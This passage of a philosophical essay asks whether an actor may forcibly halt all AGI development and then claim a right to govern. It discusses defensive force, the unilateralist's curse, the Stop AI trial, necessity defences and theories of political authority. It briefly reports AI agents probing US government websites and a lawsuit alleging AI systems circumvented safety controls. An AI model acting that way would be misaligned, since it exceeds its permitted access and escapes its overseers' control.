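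Simmons's examples are easy partly because everyone can tell there is an emergency. The people in the lifeboat can see the water coming over the side. But experts disagree about how dangerous AGI is, and the companies that were stopped would probably deny that there had been an emergency. The actor therefore needs a more precise test than the principle that anyone may act in a crisis.

### What defending other people requires

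Philosophers who write about defensive force mostly agree on four conditions, though they dispute the details. Suppose a woman in a parked car sees a man with a knife running at a stranger and knocks the attacker down with the car door.

- The threat must be real. If the man is rehearsing a scene for a film, there is nobody to defend.
- The force must be necessary. If a shout would have stopped him, she should have shouted.
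- The harm must be proportionate. She may break his arm to prevent a killing, but not to prevent the theft of an umbrella.
- Harm to bystanders needs a much stronger justification than harm to the attacker. She may not drive through a bus queue to reach him.

In the running case, the rival's project meets the threat condition. But the actor halted every large training run in the world, and most of the other companies were not weeks away from anything dangerous, so they were more like bystanders than attackers.

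The actor could answer that it had no way to stop only the rival, perhaps because it could not tell which data centres the rival was using. This would justify a worldwide halt until the actor could identify the dangerous run. The actor could also argue, as Yudkowsky does, that if one developer is stopped, the next will cause the catastrophe instead. But if the next developer is two years away, that leaves two years to persuade it or pass a law, and it is wrong to use force against someone now because they will probably become a threat later.

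Defenders of early action reply that what matters is whether waiting would lose the last opportunity to prevent the harm, not how soon the harm will come. For example, a hostage whose captor plans to kill him on Friday may break a window on Tuesday if Tuesday is his only chance to escape. The reply seems correct, but it requires the actor to know that no later opportunity will arise, which is much harder to know than whether one rival is about to finish a training run.

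Proportionality looks easier to satisfy. The halt kills nobody, although people lose money and work, and it delays whatever good AGI would have done. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that no country should race to build AGI, but they acknowledge that AGI under human control might cure diseases and speed up economic growth. But a one per cent chance of AGI killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a one in a thousand chance amounts to eight million.

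This arithmetic should make people uneasy, because it would justify anyone with a small but sincere fear of extinction in imposing almost any financial loss on everyone else. It also leaves out the harm that the intervention might cause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI, where "catastrophic" means at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. If a halt had a one per cent chance of starting such a war, that chance alone would add at least a million expected deaths. Even if nobody died in the end, the actor would not have been justified in assuming beforehand that the halt would be bloodless.

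Some of the halted runs belonged to people who threatened nobody, such as a team training a large model to predict the shapes of proteins. Most philosophers accept that a person may damage an innocent party's property to prevent a far greater harm, as when a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin. They usually add that the hiker should pay for the damage, and the protein researchers could similarly claim compensation.

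### Acting on the facts or on the evidence

If the man with the knife was rehearsing for a film and the camera was out of sight, the woman should not have hit him, but it is hard to blame her. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), distinguished between what is wrong given all the facts and what is wrong given the evidence a person has. Her act was wrong only in the first, fact-relative sense. An act can also be wrong given the evidence but not given the facts, as when someone knocks a stranger down out of dislike and happens to prevent a murder.

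Suppose the rival's AGI would have been docile. The actor's evidence still justified the intervention, but it imposed enormous losses and prevented no harm. Now suppose an engineer at the rival company has test results, unknown to the actor, that show the system is safe. Given her evidence, she may be justified in trying to restart the run, while the actor is justified in trying to stop her. This result is awkward, but their liberties conflict just as the boxers' do.

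People deciding what to do can only use the evidence they have, so the evidence-relative standard is the practical one. Under this standard, the more an act will harm other people, the more the actor has to check first. An actor that halts the world's AI research because of one leaked memo has acted wrongly on its evidence, even if the memo later turns out to be accurate. If it could have asked the engineer for her test results without alerting anyone who would hurry the launch, it should have done so.

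### Does defence need authorization?

Wars raise the same problem on a larger scale, and the traditional answer is that private parties may not start them. Thomas Aquinas held that a just war needs the authority of a ruler as well as a just cause and a right intention. One of his reasons was that private people can take their grievances to a superior's court. That reason applies only weakly to the running case, because no court with authority over every country could decide the matter within weeks.

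In *Cosmopolitanism, Just War Theory and Legitimate Authority* (2008), Cécile Fabre argued for dropping the requirement of legitimate authority. She starts from individuals, who have basic rights and may defend them by force against unjust attack. States have a right to wage war only because war can protect those rights. If a state cannot or will not protect these rights, it would be strange for the right of defence to vanish, so the individuals, or a group acting for them, may hold it themselves.

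On Fabre's view, a group that meets the other conditions for a just war should not be disqualified merely because it is not a state. One worry is that private groups will judge badly or start wars they can't control. But a group that can't control its war already fails the conditions of proportionality and a reasonable chance of success, and many states fail them too.

Seth Lazar's *Authorization and the Morality of War* (2016) argues that authorization matters, but that a war fought without it can still be justified. Fighting on behalf of people who have not authorized it has a moral drawback, which counts against the war's proportionality. Authorization also lets members of a community transfer their own reasons for fighting to those who fight for them. For example, a woman may have reasons to defend her home that a stranger lacks, and by asking for his help she lets him act on them. So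 the same war could be proportionate if an authorized democracy fought it and disproportionate if an unauthorized group did.

In the running case, eight billion people benefit from a halt that nobody asked them about, and some would have refused it. A man with a fatal illness might accept a ten per cent risk of catastrophe for a good chance that AGI would find a cure. His preference does not settle the matter, since the risk falls on everyone else too, but it means that the actor is choosing between people's interests as well as protecting them. If extinction really was weeks away, the moral drawback that Lazar describes is too small to change the verdict. It matters more when the danger is uncertain or the losses are severe, as would very likely be the case for a real actor.

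### The unilateralist's curse

Even a well-meaning actor should worry about how many others are in the same position. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider groups in which any one member can do something that affects everyone. If each member acts on their own judgement, the decision falls to whoever views the act most favourably, who is often the person who has made the largest mistake.

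Suppose that 20 actors could each halt AI development, that a halt would in fact be wrong, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. Each then has a 95 per cent chance of holding back. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, about 36 per cent. So the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

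If twenty people can each halt AGI alone, and each independently judges correctly 95 per cent of the time, at least one will halt it wrongly in almost two out of three cases where it should go ahead. To counter this "unilateralist's curse", Bostrom and his colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", by which people in this position become less ready to act alone. They could pool their information, defer to a group vote, or discount their own judgement to allow for the curse.

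One objection to deferring to the group is that it could prevent a rescue the world needs. How serious this is depends on how much agreement the actor needs. Suppose each of the 20 has a 60 per cent chance of recognizing a real emergency, again independently.

| Actors who must agree before anyone acts | Chance of a wrongful halt when there is no emergency | Chance that nobody acts in a real emergency |
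|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | Less than one in a million |
| 2 | 26% | Less than one in a million |
| 3 | 8% | About one in 200,000 |
| 11 (a majority) | Less than one in a billion | 24% |

Waiting for a majority would be dangerous, but on these numbers an actor would lose almost nothing by first obtaining the independent agreement of two others. The curse is therefore a strong argument for seeking a second and third opinion, though a weak one for leaving every decision to the United Nations. In the running case, there may be time to seek those opinions even with only weeks left.

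The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they probably would not be. AI safety researchers read the same papers and talk to one another, so a persuasive but mistaken argument could convince most of them at once. If all 20 made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful halt would fall back to 5 per cent, but a second opinion would then be worthless because it would only repeat the first. If errors were independent but only three actors could carry out a halt, the chance would be about 14 per cent.

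Defenders of intervention can reply that the unilateralist's curse also applies to building AGI, because one laboratory can make that decision for everybody. If 20 laboratories each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that their unsafe system is safe, the chance that at least one of them launches it is about 64 per cent. This is a good argument that somebody should be able to stop laboratories from deciding alone, but it doesn't show that whoever volunteers to stop them has better judgement than they do.

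### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher, has argued before a San Francisco jury that necessity justified her attempt to obstruct the development of AGI. She belongs to Stop AI, which wants a permanent international ban on AI development. On 22 February 2025 she and other members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026), police told them they could keep protesting on the public sidewalk a few feet away. They refused to move, so officers cited them and cut the chain.

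Stop AI had already argued, when it announced an earlier case against two other members, that their blockades were justified because OpenAI was building something that could kill everyone. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to make a similar argument. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that she had also subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but that the court quashed the subpoena. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, did testify. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that he argued that increasingly capable AI should be developed further only with rigorous safety guarantees.

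In June 2026 the jury found her guilty of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. Three of the four convictions seem to have stood. Mishaan told the local news site Gazetteer SF (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*) that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the business interference charge "because of first amendment issues". She presumably meant the first of the four charges, although reports of Kaufmyn's jailing in August still listed it. Her sentence was 14 days, of which she had to serve seven.

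It is less clear what the judge told the jury about necessity. When the trial opened, he had not yet ruled on whether to allow the defence. NDTV quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher who supported her, as saying that the jury rejected it, and IBTimes UK reports the same. The jurors therefore probably heard the argument in some form. But neither outlet quotes an instruction, and the District Attorney's announcement does not mention necessity. If the judge told the jurors to disregard the defence, they could have convicted her without considering whether the blockade was necessary.

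California judges can withhold the defence when a defendant lacks substantial evidence for any part of it. The appeal ruling in animallaw.info's *People v. Hsiung* (2026) lists what a defendant needs to show:

1. They broke the law to prevent a significant evil.
2. They had no adequate alternative.
3. They did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided.
4. They believed in good faith that the act was necessary.
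5. That belief was objectively reasonable.
6. They did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

This is close to the philosophers' test, and because it requires a reasonable belief, it depends largely on evidence. But courts apply it narrowly. Wayne Hsiung, an animal rights activist, helped organize the removal of sick birds from two poultry farms. Simpson (2026), in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, explains that the court required an emergency threatening physical harm and found that Hsiung's months of preparation undermined his claim to have faced one. He had also not used a legal procedure for reporting animal cruelty, although he had already taken his evidence to the sheriff and the district attorney, who did nothing.

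The ruling came in April, several weeks before Kaufmyn's conviction, and its reasoning is a problem for anyone who plans a decisive intervention, because halting every training run in the world would take preparation. But preparation is weak evidence against an emergency, since fire brigades also prepare. A fairer test would be whether the actor could have used that time to pursue a lawful remedy.

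The court also looked to public policy to decide which evils count. It cited an earlier case in which a man could not plead necessity for crimes he committed while demonstrating outside an abortion clinic, because abortion was a protected right. A judge could reason similarly that if the legislature permits companies to train advanced AI, the training is not an evil that a private citizen may break the law to prevent. A moral argument from necessity has no such restriction, since a legislature can be wrong about what is dangerous.

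The court did reverse two of Hsiung's convictions on another ground. It held that the jury should have heard evidence that he honestly, though mistakenly, believed necessity made his actions lawful. Such a belief could mean that he lacked the intent required for some crimes, including trespass with intent to interfere with a business, one of the charges against Kaufmyn. California's attorney general objected that this made "a defendant's own moral code" a defence. By July, according to *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026), both sides had asked the state's supreme court to review the case. The attorney general's worry is much the same as the unilateralist's curse, because if sincere belief is enough, the people who act will include those who are sincerely mistaken.

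Kaufmyn's blockade would also have had difficulty meeting the moral conditions. It could not have averted the danger she feared, because the police cut the chain and OpenAI's competitors were working as usual. She told the news programme Democracy Now! from jail, in *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, that the world needed to be aware of what the companies were doing. Raising awareness is a reason to protest, and some unlawful protests are justified, but raising awareness is different from stopping a catastrophe. We can therefore learn little from her conviction about an actor who could stop one.

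We would not have learned much more from an acquittal. As the Hsiung ruling explains, necessity is a policy decision not to punish someone despite proof of the crime. A jury that accepted the defence would have excused only one blockade on one day. Juries do not normally give reasons, so we might not have known whether it had accepted the defence, and a trial verdict does not bind later courts. OpenAI could still have called the police the next morning, or sued, although some campaigners had hoped that winning such a case would leave them free to keep blocking its entrances. In Hohfeld's terms, an acquittal would have protected Kaufmyn from punishment without giving her any power over OpenAI, which would have had no new duty to stop training its models or to keep its entrances closed.

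### Lawful alternatives in late 2026

A necessity defense fails if a lawful alternative would have averted the harm. For Kaufmyn, the relevant alternatives are those available in February 2025. By December 2026, anyone considering stopping AGI by force had several more lawful alternatives.

Some of the companies had slowed down on their own. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed his company to admitting outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, was due to take effect in January 2027. None of these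 measures could guarantee a halt. A company can end its own pause, an evaluator at one laboratory has no control over another, and a dialogue does not bind governments as a treaty would.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, seeking to freeze the development of frontier AI (Nagle 2026, *Just the Docs*). Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the suit's evidence that AI systems have circumvented safety controls credible, but calls its claims about existential threats speculative. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported doubts among lawyers that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. Still, the nonprofits were asking for much the same thing that Stop AI had tried to obtain with a padlock, and a judge, unlike the protesters, had the authority to order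 it.

Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers, told Democracy Now! that governments should criminalize the creation of superintelligence, as they do the private building of nuclear bombs. He said most people he spoke to in Congress had not heard about these issues and were often very concerned when they did. If he is right, persuasion had barely begun by 2026, which weakens any claim that force was the only option left.

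Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are also hopeful about cooperation between states, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence. They argue that whether one country races depends partly on whether its rival does, so each can influence the other by holding back. Their argument is about racing, but it also counts against an early unilateral halt, since a country whose data centres had just been shut down would probably be less willing to cooperate.

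An alternative to acting alone has to work in time and reach the party that poses the danger. If there were years to spare, a lawsuit or a treaty might be adequate even with a modest chance of success, because people could try something else if it failed. Neither would probably be finished within weeks. A court can sometimes issue an emergency order within days, though, so an actor whose rival was a company in San Francisco should at least ask for one. If the rival were a foreign government's laboratory, no local judge could help, and the moral case for acting alone would be stronger. But the actor would then be intruding on another state, and international law has its own narrow rules about necessity.

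## Does preventing a catastrophe give the rescuer a right to rule?

Suppose the actor in the running case met every condition for acting alone. The rival's AGI would have killed people, no court or government could have stopped it in time, and the halt did no more damage than necessary. But some companies will rebuild such a system unless someone stops them. The actor now claims that saving the world from a danger that can return entitles the rescuer to govern the people who could bring it back.

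The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* contrasts voluntarists, who hold that people come under an authority only through something like their own consent, with non-voluntarists, who hold that the value of a just and effective legal system is enough to give it authority. A rescuer that nobody chose could claim a right to rule only if non-voluntarism is correct.

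### The business that may not enrol you

Simmons distinguishes two ways of evaluating an institution. A generic evaluation is about how good the institution is for people in general, for example how just it is or how much happier it makes its subjects overall. A transactional evaluation is about the institution's past dealings with a particular person, such as whether she consented to its rule or accepted benefits from it.

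Simmons compares the state to a business. An insurance company may be efficient and charitable, offer cheap policies and treat its willing customers well, but it may not sign you up without asking and send you the bill. He admits that states do more important things than insurers, such as suppressing violence and enforcing rights, but he thinks usefulness gives neither of them a right to the participation of unwilling free people. A business may resist people who try to wreck it, but declining to buy a policy doesn't count as trying to wreck it. Simmons holds this view even if the business, or the state, would collapse without the people who decline.

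Applied to the running case, his argument goes as follows:

1. An actor has a right to rule a company only if something has passed between them that creates the right, such as the company's free consent, or if accepting the actor's rule is the only way for the company to fulfil some other duty.
2. Saving everyone from a catastrophe gives the company a benefit it did not ask for, and this does not create a right to command it.
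3. The company has a duty not to build an AGI that may kill people, but it can fulfil that duty without accepting the actor's rule.
4. Therefore the actor has no right to rule the company.

The comparison with insurance is weak because someone who declines a policy mostly endangers herself, while a company that ignores the halt and starts training may endanger everyone. Simmons's view can allow for this difference, because anyone may stop a company that is threatening other people, just as anyone may restrain an attacker. But the actor may not treat a company that builds nothing dangerous as disobedient because it refused to register or to pay towards the policing.

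A defender of the actor might say that any reasonable company would have agreed to the halt if asked. Simmons discusses this kind of argument at length because many philosophers influenced by Kant and John Rawls justify states by what reasonable people would accept. He thinks it presents a generic evaluation as consent. An arrangement may be good enough that I ought to choose it, but that doesn't mean I have chosen it. He also objects that these philosophers tend to count people as reasonable only if they are already looking for a shared political solution, so anyone who would rather stay out is unreasonable by definition. In the running case, a company could reasonably accept that AGI is dangerous and want its own government to supervise it, without having agreed to be ruled by the actor.

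### Huemer's lifeboat

Michael Huemer (2025), in *An Introduction to the Problem of Authority*, describes a lifeboat that is taking on water, with too few passengers willing to bail. If you cannot persuade them, he thinks, you may take out a gun and order them to bail. You may not then tell them what to eat, or take money from some of them and give it to others, on the grounds that you kept the boat afloat. You may use only the least coercion that will save the boat. Anyone else on board would have been equally entitled to force the others to bail.

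Huemer is arguing against "content-independent" authority, the kind that covers some mistaken orders too. His argument about the running case would be:

1. In an emergency, anyone may use the least force that will avert the disaster.
2. This permission covers only orders that people need to follow for the disaster to be averted.
3. A right to rule would also cover some orders that are mistaken or unnecessary.
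4. Therefore a permission to stop AGI by force is not a right to rule.

A reader of the essay complained that this leaves no limiting principle. If you may threaten passengers to save a boat, may you also force a doctor to perform surgery that you can't afford? This matters for AGI because preventing it might require control over chip factories, power supplies and what researchers publish, so a permission to do whatever is necessary could cover much of what governments do. But the permission would never justify an order merely because the actor gave it. The actor would have to show that the danger required each measure, and a company that could show otherwise would have no duty to comply.

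Huemer then argues that no state has legitimate authority, partly because states are entitled to do only a small part of what they do. Bas van der Vossen replies, in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *On Legitimacy*, that this conclusion does not follow. A right to rule may include a right to do some wrong, so a government can be legitimate and still pass laws that it should not pass. Similarly, the passenger with the gun is not entitled to dictate meals, but this does not show that his orders about bailing lack authority. If they do lack it, that is because the passengers do not need a leader to bail.

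Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Natural Duties and Political Authority*, a reply to Huemer from the same symposium, describes a boat that does need a leader. The boat isn't leaking, but it has to reach land and nobody aboard can swim. They won't get there if everyone rows as hard as they can in whatever way they think best. They need a common course, a common stroke and turns at resting, and sensible people will disagree about all of these, so someone, Bob, has to decide. In this example, if Bob mistakenly picks a longer route, the others should still row it, because no leader is infallible. But he cannot oblige them to dance for him or to pay $50 to a woman who helped him get elected, because neither has anything to do with reaching the shore.

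Stopping AGI is mostly like bailing, because a company can leave its machines off without being directed to. It becomes more like rowing when people have to agree on which models are too dangerous to train, and a leader would be useful for that. However, the passengers appointed Bob, and the reply limits his authority to the task they appointed him for, whereas the actor in the running case appointed itself.

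### Arguments from need

Christopher Wellman's 1996 article "Liberalism, Samaritanism, and Political Legitimacy" gives an argument that does not require the rescuer to have been appointed. In his example, Beth will die unless she gets to hospital, and Alice can get her there in time only by taking Carolyn's car. Alice may take it without Carolyn's permission. Wellman thinks a state may coerce its residents for the same reason, if it secures vital benefits they could not otherwise have and does not burden them unreasonably. He assumes that without states, people would live in dangerous disorder. Extinction would be worse, and the halt would deprive most people only of the benefits they might have had from AGI. If Wellman's argument justifies ordinary government, it seems to justify policing the halt even more easily.

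This argument justifies only coercion, and Wellman needed another for the duty to obey. One resident's unpaid taxes make no noticeable difference to a state, so her duty to pay cannot come simply from other people's need for rescue. He therefore argued that it is unfair to break the law while enough others keep it. His account would not need this second argument for AGI, because one company's defiance might be enough to cause the disaster.

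Elizabeth Anscombe asked what makes a government different from a powerful criminal gang, given that both issue orders and back them with violence. In *Anscombe's Philosophy of Law*, Wilkinson (2025) reconstructs her answer as the view that authority can come from a task that serves a human need. Parents have a right to demand obedience because children need bringing up, and nobody could bring up children who never obeyed. The state's task is to protect people. A government that stopped protecting people could lapse into banditry, and a gang could become a real civil authority if its rules came to protect the people under it. This view supports the authority of an actor that intervenes decisively against AGI. However the actor came to power, its task is to protect everyone alive, and it cannot do that if companies may ignore it.

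In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), John Finnis argued that a group needs either unanimity or authority to solve a common problem, and that large groups almost never achieve unanimity. So if somebody can settle the matter for the common good, because people will in fact follow their directions, that ability presumptively gives them the authority to do so. Suppose the traffic lights fail at a busy junction and a passer-by starts waving cars through. Nobody appointed her, but drivers should follow her signals because the other drivers are following them and anyone who ignores her may cause a crash. Even if she waves the wrong lane through first, the others should still wait. On this account, her signals have the content-independence that Huemer denies to the passenger with the gun. She, and not somebody else, should be in charge because a second volunteer giving different signals would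 make the junction more dangerous.

Kant held that even people who mean no harm have a duty to live under a common law. A peaceful neighbour who stays in the "state of nature", a condition without such law, wrongs me because I have no assurance of what he will do tomorrow. This fairly describes laboratories racing to build AGI. Each one decides for itself how much danger to impose on everybody else, and even a careful laboratory's good intentions don't guarantee how it will act later. Kant also held that people must obey the government established by a successful revolution, even though the revolution was unlawful. If the actor who intervened now supplies the only effective law about AGI, people may be bound by that law regardless of how the actor gained control.

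Brinkmann (2024), in *An instrumentalist theory of political legitimacy*, argues that political power is justified primarily by its outcomes, whereas most philosophers think that consent or democracy is important. According to Choice's *Review Of "An Instrumentalist Theory Of Political Legitimacy" By M. Brinkmann* (2025), the test is how effectively the power promotes justice. An actor that prevented mass death by keeping control a while longer, and treated nobody unjustly in the process, might pass this test.

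But passing would not by itself give the actor a right to be obeyed. For Brinkmann, power is legitimate when it is morally permissible to exercise it, and he accepts that there can be legitimacy without authority or a duty to obey. Wellman's original argument has the same limit. So even if both are right, the actor may be permitted to keep the machines off, but the companies do not have to treat its orders as binding.

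Brinkmann's earlier paper, *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, also argues that a person of average abilities may be unable to find out whether a power is legitimate, partly because injustice can defeat legitimacy and can itself be hard to detect. People living under the halt would often be in this position. They could see that the actor controlled their machines, but not whether the AGI it stopped had been dangerous. Their ignorance would not make the actor's power impermissible, but they would find it very difficult to tell a rescuer from a usurper who plausibly claimed to be one.

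### Why this actor?

Even if someone must rule, it does not follow that this actor must. Philosophers call this the particularity problem. Simmons points out that a general duty to promote justice would require you to support every just state, and would give you no more reason to pay taxes to your own state than to contribute to a needier one abroad. If the actor, a coalition of governments, and an agency that answers to an international court all offered to police the halt, and each could do the job, the danger of AGI would be an equally good reason to accept any of them.

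In Wellman's example, Alice may take Carolyn's car, but so may any bystander who can drive. If a paramedic is there, Alice has no claim to be the driver, let alone to keep the car afterwards. Wellman requires that the burden on the people coerced be reasonable, so it also matters who coerces them. A company would lose more if a competitor inspected its research than if a neutral agency did, because the competitor could learn its secrets.

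Anscombe's comparison with parents raises a similar problem. Children need somebody to bring them up, but birth or adoption determines who their parents are, and a stranger may not take over even if they would do the job better. The actor would need a comparable connection to the people it wants to govern. Protecting them is at best part of one, and governments have been protecting most of the same people for much longer.

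On Brinkmann's theory, the actor should presumably give way if another body could use the same power more justly. Li (2024), in *Justifying the State, Individual Uptake, and Territorial Annexation*, also notes that on the usual view, several coercive bodies might be justified in the same territory at once, and their powers could conflict.

Li is mainly concerned with annexation, where a state unjustly seizes part of its neighbour's territory and may then govern the inhabitants well. If benefits to the population are all that justify a state, the state can "whitewash" the seizure by providing good services. Li thinks this is a reason to consider how people actually respond to a state when deciding whether its rule is justified. The actor was right to carry out the original halt, so the halt was not an unjust seizure. But if the actor then took the supervision of AI away from governments able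 to provide it, that would be much closer to an unjust seizure, and good supervision would not make up for it.

Finnis has a better answer to the particularity problem, because effectiveness can pick out a single party. At the junction, drivers should follow the woman whose signals other drivers are already following. If somebody instead parks a lorry across the road, the traffic stops, which may save lives, but nobody is following directions. What the actor has done so far is more like parking the lorry. To be effective in Finnis's sense, it would need companies and governments to treat its directions as settling what they should do, and a government that regarded it as an aggressor would be unlikely to do that. Governments already have this kind of effectiveness within their own borders, so his argument favours them, at least where they are willing to act.

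Kant's argument also favours existing governments. Most people under the halt already live under laws and courts, and Kant denied that subjects have a right to rebel against their government. States share no comparable common law, but Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that nobody may force them into a common constitution as one might force individuals, because each state already has a lawful constitution of its own. He recommended a voluntary federation instead.

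Kant also thought that law must express the united will of everyone, and that one party's will cannot bind the rest. This seems to deny a lone actor any right to rule, but 200 Proof Liberals (2020), a blog on political philosophy, cautions against taking the objection too far, because it is surely more important for people to have dependable legal rights than to have determined the law themselves. Even Anna Stilz, a philosopher who defends self-determination, gives priority to basic justice. This is a good reason to tolerate a self-appointed lawgiver when the alternative is no law at all, but a much weaker one when a coalition of governments is offering to do the same work.

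### If only this actor can do it

The actor may reply that nobody else can do the work. Suppose that it alone can detect hidden training runs, and that if it stood down, somebody would build an uncontrollable AGI within a year. If someone must police the halt, it would then have to be this actor. Simmons would have to take this reply seriously too, because his own rule makes an exception when accepting membership is the only way to fulfil another duty.

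Suppose a passenger on a ship far from port has appendicitis, and there is only one surgeon aboard. If she tells a steward to hold the lamp higher, he should do it even if the lamp was fine where it was, because arguing could endanger the patient. Within the operation, she has something very close to authority because she is the only person who can operate, but she does not become captain. David Estlund calls the idea that superior knowledge would make her captain the "expert/boss fallacy", as *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains.

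An actor that really was indispensable might similarly have narrow authority over the halt, which would be more than Huemer allows. However, the steward needs the surgeon's directions because he doesn't know how to assist at an operation, whereas a company can leave its machines off without directions. It may need directions about which smaller models it can safely train, if that limit has to be the same for everyone. So Simmons's exception would apply to a few decisions about where to set that limit, but not to the company's affairs in general.

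It also matters why nobody else can do the work. The surgeon did not arrange to be the only one on board. But if the actor keeps its detection methods secret, or has disabled the computers that governments would have used for their own monitoring, it has created the shortage of alternatives and cannot use that shortage to justify ruling. If the actor could teach others to do the work, it is indispensable only until they have learned.

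In practice, "only this actor can" would often mean that this actor can do it better. The difference might still be important. Suppose the actor has a one per cent chance each year of letting somebody build a catastrophic AGI, and a coalition of governments has a two per cent chance. Over ten years, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10 for the actor, and

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18 for the coalition.

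With billions of lives at stake, a difference of eight percentage points is enormous, so a theory that looks only at outcomes might favour the actor even if it had no other claim to rule. But that difference is a reason to use the actor's skill, which the coalition could do without letting the actor govern. It could employ the actor to look for hidden training runs and still decide for itself what to forbid and whom to punish. If the actor refused to help on those terms, it would be partly responsible for the higher risk.

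The actor is also badly placed to judge whether it is indispensable, because it may enjoy its position or fear what governments would do to it if it gave that position up. Outsiders would find its claim to be indispensable hard to check, since letting the actor leave would be dangerous if the claim were true. They could test it more safely by having another body monitor the same data centres for several months while the actor continued its own work, then comparing their findings. If the actor refused this test, people would have good reason to doubt its claim.

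### Does Simmons's standard prove too much?

Simmons thinks that no existing state is legitimate with respect to even a majority of its subjects, because so few people have freely consented to the state they live in. The actor could argue that if France and Japan have no right to rule most of their residents, its own lack of such a right is no special objection to it. It could add that anyone who obeys France without having consented could just as well obey the actor.

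One response is that a standard must be wrong if every state fails it. In his Bleeding Heart Libertarians post, van der Vossen makes this complaint about a different standard, under which a state is legitimate only if it may enforce all of its laws. He thinks calling states illegitimate is not very interesting if the only reason is that fallible human beings run them.

Simmons answers that a state's legitimacy would still affect how far it may restrict people and how far they may resist. Its quality makes a similar difference, so how good states are would matter even if none were legitimate. He adds that some illegitimate states are hopelessly evil, while others are decent and deserve support, and that states become more legitimate as they come closer to being voluntary associations.

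On these measures, the actor does much worse than an ordinary democracy. Some of a democracy's subjects have consented to it, such as immigrants who took an oath when they became citizens. Simmons suggests that states could make membership more voluntary, for example by offering different classes of citizenship or helping people who want to emigrate. The actor could offer different terms to different companies, but nobody can escape a worldwide halt by emigrating. Until somebody agrees to those terms, the actor's only dealing with the companies is a single use of force.

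Even if governments were illegitimate, the actor would not be entitled to treat them however it liked. Simmons thinks we have a moral reason not to undermine a state of a justified kind, even if it has no right to our obedience. If the actor overrides the decisions of a reasonably just government, it undermines an institution that many people depend on. The government might also be justified in stopping the actor, for the same reason anyone else would be, whether or not the actor had a duty to obey it.

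Rejecting Simmons's standard would not help the actor much, because the usual alternatives still favour governments. If democratic approval confers authority, many states have some such approval and the actor has none. If authority comes from a fair scheme of cooperation, states have at least been running one with known benefits and burdens. The actor might match a government only under a standard based on need or results, and it would then again have to explain why it should be the one to rule.

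### What a reader has to accept

None of these conclusions follows from the fact that the actor prevented a catastrophe. Each one needs at least one further premise.

| Conclusion about the actor | What a reader has to accept |
|---|---|
| It has no right to rule companies that have not agreed | Only dealings between the actor and each company could create such a right, and companies can avoid building AGI without accepting its rule |
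| It may use force while the emergency requires it, as anyone may, but has no right to be obeyed | A great enough need permits coercion, but only as much as the need requires |
| It may keep its power while this promotes justice, though companies may have no duty to obey | Outcomes are what chiefly justify power, and no available alternative would do better |
| It has authority over the halt and nothing else | A necessary task gives whoever performs it a right to the obedience the task requires, and only this actor can perform it |
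| It has authority because its directions settle the matter | The ability to solve a common problem gives a party authority, and companies and governments would in fact follow this actor's directions |
| Everyone must obey it as a lawgiver | People have a duty to live under common law, existing states cannot provide that law for AGI, and one party may impose it on all of them |

The surgeon's authority is the hardest of these to dismiss, because without it the steward would be entitled to stop and argue about the lamp. But her authority depended on her being the only surgeon on a ship that could not reach port. Governments already inspect nuclear power stations and chemical plants, with mixed success, so an actor that claimed to be the only possible inspector of data centres would need strong evidence.

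## May the actor enforce the halt against others?

An actor that claims no right to govern anyone may still want to keep the machines off. It could enforce the halt by watching for new dangers and stopping each one as it arises, in which case every intervention would need its own justification, as the first halt did. Or it could announce a standing rule, such as a limit on the computation anyone may use for training, and penalize whoever breaks it. Such a rule would apply to everyone in advance, and the actor would not have to show that a particular offender had endangered anyone.

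Suppose a dog on your street keeps attacking children. You or any passer-by may pull it off each time, but you may not forbid everyone on the street to keep a dog over ten kilos and then fine the owner of a gentle Labrador.

### Three rebuilders

Suppose three parties in the running case start work again a month after the halt:

- A laboratory secretly resumes the run that the actor interrupted, and will finish an uncontrollable AGI within days.
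- A weather institute builds a computing cluster as large as any that the actor shut down, but will use it only for forecasts.
- A university researcher publishes a method for training models with less computation.

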